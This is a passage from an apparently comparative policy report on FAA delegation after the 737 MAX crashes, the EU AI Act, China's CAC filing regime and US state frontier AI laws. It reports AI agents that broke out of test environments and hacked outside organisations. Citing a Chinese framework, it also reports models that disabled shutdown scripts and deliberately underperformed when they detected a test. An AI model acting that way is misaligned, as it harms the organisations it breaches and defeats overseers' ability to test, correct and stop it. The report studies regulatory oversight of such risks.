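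The House committee blamed excessive delegation for weakening the FAA's oversight. JATR thought that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is sufficiently involved. JATR's view seems more accurate, although the FAA was not sufficiently involved. If the agency had stopped delegating, 24 engineers would have had to take over work that occupied 1,500 people, and they would still have lacked an accurate description of MCAS. A duty to report every major design change would have been more likely to expose the flaw, provided someone at the FAA had the time and skill to read the reports.

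### The defence of delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. Most aviation authorities worldwide also delegate, because it gives them access to expertise they could not easily hire. Manufacturers have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes, which hurt sales and can ground a whole fleet.

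The safety record is weaker evidence for the present system than it appears. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to it, and many of the aircraft flying in those years were certified before the FAA let Boeing choose its own representatives. Regulators grounded two of the airliners that Boeing developed under the newer arrangement, the 787 in 2013 after battery fires and the MAX in 2019. The MAX had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights, compared with a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million.

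### How foreign regulators responded

Other countries had usually accepted most of the FAA's findings on American aircraft instead of repeating its work. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. That day the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Once new satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two accidents, the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did.

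Regulators disagreed about what to do when the evidence was inconclusive. Before certification, such evidence should have kept the MAX on the ground. Once the aircraft was in service, the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause before grounding it, while other regulators thought two similar crashes were reason enough. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency had told pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

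AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called JATR's findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leader among the world's regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency carried out its own review of the MAX, which covered the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS. Good Morning America reported that authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met in London in September 2020 to review Boeing's proposed pilot training.

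FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA let the plane return to service in November 2020, with simulator training for MAX pilots. Canada and the EU waited until January 2021 and added their own conditions, including a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

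### The 2020 reform and delegation in 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over it. Manufacturers must now tell the agency about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, and how that system could fail. The FAA cannot delegate the review of a critical design feature's safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve each of the manufacturer's representatives, who have a right to contact its staff directly. Managers who interfere with the representatives' work can be fined. The law also authorised more money for specialist staff.

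These changes address all three weaknesses, but they still rely on manufacturers to report accurately and on the FAA to understand what it receives. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, all of which the FAA accepted, and warned that it was "not clear" whether the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. In early 2024 an expert panel required by the 2020 law still found that Boeing's structure left its representatives open to retaliation.

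Boeing also lost some of its delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over this final check for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the aircraft to 38 a month.

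From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the airworthiness certificates. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA gave the job back to Boeing (Funk, 2026, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*). The agency plans to spend the time saved looking for defects earlier in production. The trial is reasonable evidence that Boeing can do routine inspections as strictly as the FAA, at least while the FAA is checking alongside it. Judging a new system like MCAS is much harder, because inspectors cannot simply compare it with a design the FAA has already approved. Boeing's representatives still do that work as well, under an authorisation that the FAA renewed for three years in June 2025.

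## The European Union's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024), most companies with high-risk AI systems will certify their products in their own name. Boeing's employees also approved much of their own company's work, but they formally did so on behalf of the FAA.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and contains two separate sets of rules on proof. The first covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must show that the system meets a list of requirements before selling it. The second covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce the models' dangers under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. The Act also bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires labels on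 some AI-generated content, but it leaves most other AI unregulated.

### Internal control and notified bodies

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device or a lift. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose falls into one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

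The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In seven of the eight areas, the provider assesses its own compliance through a procedure called internal control, and no outsider sees its technical documentation unless an authority asks for it. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the documentation with the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

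The exception is biometrics, which includes software that recognises faces in a crowd or guesses people's emotions. These systems may need a check by a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical rules written by Europe's standards organisations. The provider generally has to use a notified body if no such standards exist or if it has applied them only in part.

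The notified body examines the provider's quality management and documentation, and can run its own tests. If all other reasonable means fail, it can demand access to the trained model. As with drug approval, a provider on this route cannot sell the system until it has a certificate. But the provider usually chooses and pays its notified body, which creates a conflict of interest. A 2026 amendment partly removes this conflict where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the biometric system built on it. In those cases, the Commission now takes charge of the check and appoints the notified body, although the provider still pays.

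AI inside other regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. A notified body that already checks a medical device will check its AI as well. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers can still skip it if they also follow standards covering the AI Act's requirements.

A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that under internal control no regulator reviews the plan.

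The Commission can extend notified-body checks to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. A shortage of notified bodies could therefore keep self-assessment in place even if it is working badly.

### Systems that providers declare not high-risk

A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it falls into one of the eight areas. The system must pose no significant risk of harm and do only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a decision a person will make. Software that converts CVs into a common format could qualify, but software that ranks applicants could not, because it profiles people, which always makes a system in these areas high-risk.

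The provider makes this judgement itself, but it must write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to an authority on request. This is stricter than the American planting exemption of 2020, which developers could use without telling anyone. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

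In 2025, the Commission proposed to stop registering AI systems for which the provider claims an exemption. Lawmakers kept the register but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption. The public will still be able to see which exemption the provider claims.

### How a standard shifts the burden

The Act's requirements are general. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its remaining risks must be "acceptable", but the Act does not set a maximum error rate. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. A provider that follows one receives a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

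Suppose a standard required providers of recruitment software to test it on 1,000 past applications from each large ethnic group, and allowed the groups' success rates to differ by no more than a set amount. A provider whose software passed would have met its burden of proof on that point, and a regulator that still suspected discrimination would have to find the evidence. Without the standard, the provider would have to persuade the regulator that its test was suitable and the result good enough.

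Under the presumption of conformity, a weak standard would therefore shift the burden of proof to the regulator with little evidence of safety. Companies supply many of the experts who draft these standards, which elected politicians do not vote on.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

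The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or 10 trillion trillion. Developers can estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments, needs about 6 × 10^24 operations and falls below the threshold. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on the same data, needs about 1.2 × 10^25 and falls just above it. The amount of computation is easy to measure but indicates only roughly how dangerous a model is.

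ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* gives the text of the duty to notify. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will do so. Since a developer can do the calculation when it plans the training, it may have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. For example, a training run might have gone so badly that the model performs worse than much smaller ones. The consultancy EY (2025) notes that the Commission decides whether the arguments are sufficiently substantiated. The developer bears the burden of proof, because a model above the threshold stays classified as posing systemic risk unless the Commission accepts the rebuttal.

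The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. A developer that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait six months and present new reasons.

None of this prevents the developer from releasing the model. If the rebuttal fails, the developer must test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

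### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how to carry out these duties, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires a developer to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The framework must cover four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each danger, the developer defines levels of risk, usually by what the model can do, and states which precautions each level requires. The developer must also estimate when its future models will exceed the highest level reached so far.

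Before releasing a model, the developer must write a model report describing the model, the tests and their results, and the precautions. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much margin for error there is, and what could make that explanation false. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can submit an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later.

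Independent evaluators must usually test the model as well. The developer can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Code sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Each developer writes its own criteria, tests its model against them and decides whether to proceed. Two developers could each follow their own framework and still disagree on whether to release a model that helps a biology student with most steps of making a pathogen. The AI Office can object that a framework is inadequate, but developers do not have to wait for its opinion before releasing a model.

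Signing the Code makes it easier for developers to show that they comply, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. Developers that do not sign must show by other adequate means that they comply.

| System or model | What the provider must establish | Who decides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk use outside biometrics | The system meets the Act's requirements | The provider | Sale goes ahead |
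| Biometric system, no harmonised standards | The system meets the Act's requirements | A notified body | No sale |
| System claimed not to be high-risk | It poses no significant risk | The provider | Sale goes ahead |
| Model above 10^25 operations that contests its status | It exceptionally poses no systemic risk | The Commission | The extra duties apply |
| Model with systemic risk | It has assessed and reduced the risks | The developer, with later supervision | Release goes ahead |

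The third-party checks in the table apply to biometric systems that may affect one person at a time, while developers decide for themselves whether to release a model that might help someone carry out a large cyberattack. This is partly because notified bodies have long experience assessing products but none assessing catastrophic risks from general-purpose models.

### What the AI Office can order

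The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four: the Commission can demand documents and information, test a model or have experts test it, order changes, and impose fines. An order can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.

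*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But developers can release a model without an evaluation, so the Commission has to choose to act. It also has to produce evidence. The Act allows it to order measures against a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is lower than proof that harm is likely, but it would be hard to meet without skilled testers and good access to the model.

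The Commission will usually hold talks with the developer before issuing an order. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

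The AI Office has separate powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same company makes the system and the underlying model. It can enter the company's offices in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If the company resists, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover.

### Enforcement since August 2026

So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received them, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

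The more difficult cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of testing environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model entered three organisations' systems. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office's questions to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

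In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

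The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so lawyers doubt that it covers escapes during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans say that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. That argument would probably be stronger for a model that was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act has a serious gap, because an AI model can damage outside systems before its release.

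The incidents also show how much the regulator depends on what companies report. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing leading models from both companies, but its access seems to have come from cooperation rather than an order under the Act.

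### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The rules for the eight sensitive areas will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties of general-purpose model developers stayed in force, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

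Lawmakers' two main reasons were that standards and official guidance were late, and that the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not in place on time. In 2023, the Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission also missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It had only a draft by July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement.

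For most high-risk systems, these failures made compliance harder but did not prevent it. Without a harmonised standard, a company selling recruitment software can still legally certify itself, although a regulator may later disagree with its choice of tests. A company selling a new facial recognition system without a standard must instead be assessed by a notified body, which a national authority has to designate. In a country with no such authority and few assessors nearby, keeping the original date could have stopped sales for reasons unrelated to the product's safety.

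Missing standards and authorities therefore explain much of the delay, but they do not explain why lawmakers also used the Omnibus to shorten entries in the public register and move AI in machinery out of the Act's main system. The AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the machinery change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and calls the Omnibus the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. The Commission must still write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so AI in machinery is not completely exempt.

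The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once enough standards and guidance were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty and prevents slow standards committees from postponing the law again without a vote. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will face the same difficulty as before.

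The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Suppose two firms make the same software for ranking job applicants, and one launches it in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Only the second must meet the requirements, and the first can keep selling new copies of its version unless it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release early and to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

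### Cost and trust

Business critics say companies must pay for compliance long before anyone can see a benefit. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Union conceded in the Omnibus that the burden was heavier than expected.

The size of that burden depends heavily on the company. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5 to 9 percent of the development cost in total. But in a supporting study, Andrea Renda and colleagues put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. A start-up with one product could spend more on the management system than on developing the product. A company with 50 products could spread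 the cost across them, at €3,860 to €6,600 each, and a medical device maker that already has a similar system might spend very little.

These figures are forecasts, and nobody can yet compare them with the harm the rules prevent, because the rules do not apply yet. The postponement reduces costs for companies that had not prepared for August 2026, but companies that had prepared have already spent the money and will compete until at least December 2027 with rivals that have not. The Omnibus also simplifies documentation and quality management requirements for smaller companies, which addresses the expense more directly than a delay does.

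When Meta refused to sign the Code for general-purpose models, it said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit, since each developer must decide what risk is acceptable without knowing whether the AI Office will agree. A common limit would reduce this uncertainty but leave developers less freedom.

Other critics think the Act trusts developers too much. In an open letter, The Future Society, two other campaign groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories want the EU to develop the ability to verify what companies tell it, including how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. They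 also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

Their criticism is stronger for models than for most high-risk uses. If recruitment software discriminates, rejected applicants can complain, and an authority can test the software on past applications. If a developer underestimates its model's ability to plan cyberattacks, there may be no such evidence until an attack happens. Checking the developer's results would require testers who could repeat its experiments. In June 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

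## China's security assessment and filing of AI services

A company that wants to offer a general-purpose chatbot to the public in China must first test it against a national standard, report the results and let officials try it. It can launch once the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has accepted the service for filing. Under Chinese law this is a registration, but it works much like premarket approval. In the European Union, developers can release such a chatbot before any regulator has looked at it.

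### Which services have to file

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API (an interface that other software can call). They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank can therefore build an assistant for its own staff without filing it, and a laboratory can train a model of any capability as long as the public has no access to it.

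Only public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and a filing, which roughly means services that could influence public opinion or prompt people to act together. In practice, this differs little from an earlier draft, which the Library of Congress (2023) noted would have required an assessment for every public service. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reports from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 that the filing generally covers all public-facing products and may cover some intended only for businesses.

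Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation, and can have foreign services blocked.

### How filing works

The filing procedure began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. Companies had to file within 10 working days of starting the service, so filing was not a condition of release. The Interim Measures refer to this procedure and do not require companies to wait for a decision.

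For generative AI, the CAC added a second and much harder stage, which Chinese lawyers call large model filing. The company submits its own safety assessment, user agreement, data labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. If officials do not like how the model behaves, the company adjusts it and tries again. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that outside agencies do the testing for the CAC.

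Bit Wise's sources disagreed about the role of the provincial offices. Some thought these offices ran their own tests, and others thought they only passed the documents to the CAC in Beijing, which completes the filing in either case. Provincial offices also handle a simpler registration for apps that directly call a model the CAC has already filed. These apps must display the model's name and filing number.

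Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes companies registering their assessments with local offices instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan describes what is in effect a licensing regime, because officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's description. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time repeating testing and adjustment while its product stays off the market. Baidu, for example, unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after officials had cleared it.

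The 2022 rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the large-model stage, and the CAC announces completed filings without reporting how long they took, so outsiders cannot calculate a typical wait.

The number of filings has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* shows 302 services at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 apps registered locally, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC filed 133 services in September and October, or about 15 a week.

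### The standard and its thresholds

Chinese companies have had numerical targets since early 2024, while European companies are still waiting for harmonised standards. The targets first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. That document became the basis for *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect in November 2025. The new standard (GB/T 45654) is recommended, not compulsory, but it is intended to support filing. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

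The standard lists 31 risks. It classes eight as violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

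Checks begin with the training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company cannot use that source. It then filters the remaining data and tests both the data and the model:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
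| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90 percent requirement is in the main text of the 2025 standard. The other figures in the table are in an appendix of reference methods, so companies have more room to argue for a different test.

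To test the model's answers, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 50 must cover each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 must cover each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions from its bank and its staff find 915 of the answers (91.5 percent) acceptable, which is a pass. The software check gives 93 percent. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96 percent) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4 percent), so it passes those tests as well. The test on questions the model should answer prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. These questions must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes.

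The 90 percent threshold is an average across all 31 risks, with no minimum for any one of them. If the bank has 20 questions about endangering people's health, about ten will appear in a sample of 1,000. A model could give a dangerous answer to all ten and still score 99 percent. The threshold is less lax than it sounds, however, because the test applies to the model's raw output, before the service's keyword filters remove anything.

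A company that writes its own questions can also prepare the model for them. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and it does not require a separate set of questions for the final assessment. The 2024 version let companies assess themselves or hire a third party. A company that assessed itself needed signatures from its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance. The signatures make it easier to hold someone responsible for a false report, but only the officials' own testing can show whether the model does as well on questions the company has not seen.

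### Whether publishing open weights needs a filing

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. The Interim Measures do not mention this practice. They regulate services that provide content to the public, and a company that only uploads files to a site such as Hugging Face does not run such a service. The most natural reading is therefore that publishing weights alone does not require a filing. However, the measures also cover services provided through "other means", which officials could interpret to include downloads.

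The same company does need to file if it offers the model to the Chinese public through a chatbot or an API. So does another company that downloads the weights and runs its own public chatbot, unless it can use the simpler registration for apps that call a filed model. The 2024 standard limited providers to building on filed foundation models, but the 2025 standard dropped this rule. Courts may also hold the second company responsible for what it does with the model. In a case described by Just Security, a court treated modifying an open model and selling a service built on it as reasons for greater responsibility. None of this affects someone who downloads the weights for private use or uses them abroad.

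The government has so far encouraged developers to publish their models' weights. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) explain that publication helps China make up for its shortage of computing power, because developers elsewhere improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to them. It also lets government, financial and military users run models offline on classified data. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which had just ranked first on a leaderboard for web design code.

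Stricter rules are under discussion, but none had become law as of August. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed requiring filing for basic open-source technology, applying security assessments and export controls to frontier technology, and generally banning the publication of technology central to national security. The Commerce Ministry has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

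An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China. This argument is reasonable for large campaigns that need many copies of a model, but much weaker for a danger such as help with making a pathogen, where one copy on rented hardware might be enough.

### Severe risks in the rules of 2025 and 2026

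Under the 2024 document, providers were to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. The document set no test for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard, which companies now use for filing, leaves out the passage and so covers severe risks even less.

China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to mention AI, but the revision created no new binding duties for AI developers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. New rules on AI companions are more demanding, though they address a different kind of harm. The newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the rules require parental consent for children under 14 and ban virtual partners for minors.

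China addresses severe AI risks mainly in guidance. The second version of TC260's safety framework, published in 2025, said more about catastrophic risks and open-source models than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more specific, describing models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer cannot fix every copy.

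This framework does not bind companies. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick regulators could use when supervising companies. Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official quoted in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), acknowledged that China still lacked routine expert testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. This suggests the filing tests did not yet cover these problems well.

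### A working gate, mainly for political content

China's system is good evidence that a government can examine AI services before release without stopping the industry. Regulators have handled more than a thousand services, and Chinese developers have continued to produce competitive models. Companies also know in advance much of what they must show, unlike the American developers described in the Cato Institute's complaint.

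The number of filings does not show how carefully officials examine each service. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the harder procedure to high-risk models. In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC filed about 50 services a month, two and a half times the rate in 2024. The increase could reflect more staff, better testing or less scrutiny. The CAC does not publish rejections or withdrawn applications, so outsiders cannot estimate how many good services it keeps out or how many harmful ones it lets through.

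The argument that the system is mainly a political filter is based on what it tests. At least 850 questions in the bank must cover the 17 political and discrimination risks, and the questions a model should refuse need to cover only those 17. A model would probably lose marks for accurately describing the 1989 Tiananmen killings. There is no official information on what the CAC's own testers ask, but all the insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be central.

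The standard's list of 31 risks does not include biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or national security, but it could also meet the standard without one. A refusal shows only that the model did not help with that request. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, testers would have to give it tools and a target and see how far it got. The difference between refusing to help and being unable to help matters especially for open-weight models, because a user who removes the model's tendency to refuse keeps its abilities.

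The CAC could add tests of dangerous capabilities to the filing without a new law, since the Interim Measures leave the content of the security assessment to other rules. It would need testers with different skills from those who check political content. But the measures do not apply until a company offers its model to the public, so the tests would come too late for a model that escaped during development, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026.

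## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and developers face fines if they break them. Chinese chatbot developers, by contrast, have to meet targets in a national standard. The state laws don't require an official to approve a framework or a model, so developers decide whether to release a model. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two will apply from 1 January 2027.

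The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois can affect the whole industry. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes every major developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models across the country.

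### The bill California rejected

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold. Critics pointed out that computing becomes cheaper every year, so the bill would eventually cover ordinary models too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that lawmakers therefore limited the bill to models whose training computation also cost at least $100 million.

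The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut its model down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Courts apply a similar test to drivers and surgeons, by asking what a careful person would have done. A developer could therefore have followed its safety plan fully and still lost in court because the plan was weak.

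SB 1047 would have let developers assess the risk of their own models and release them without prior approval. The state attorney general would have had to prove in court that a developer had been careless. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent danger, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

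Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They did not endorse any particular bill, but Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the new bill as much narrower than SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened it after industry lobbying and gave up liability provisions. Newsom signed it a year after the veto, although it used the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations.

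### What the three laws require

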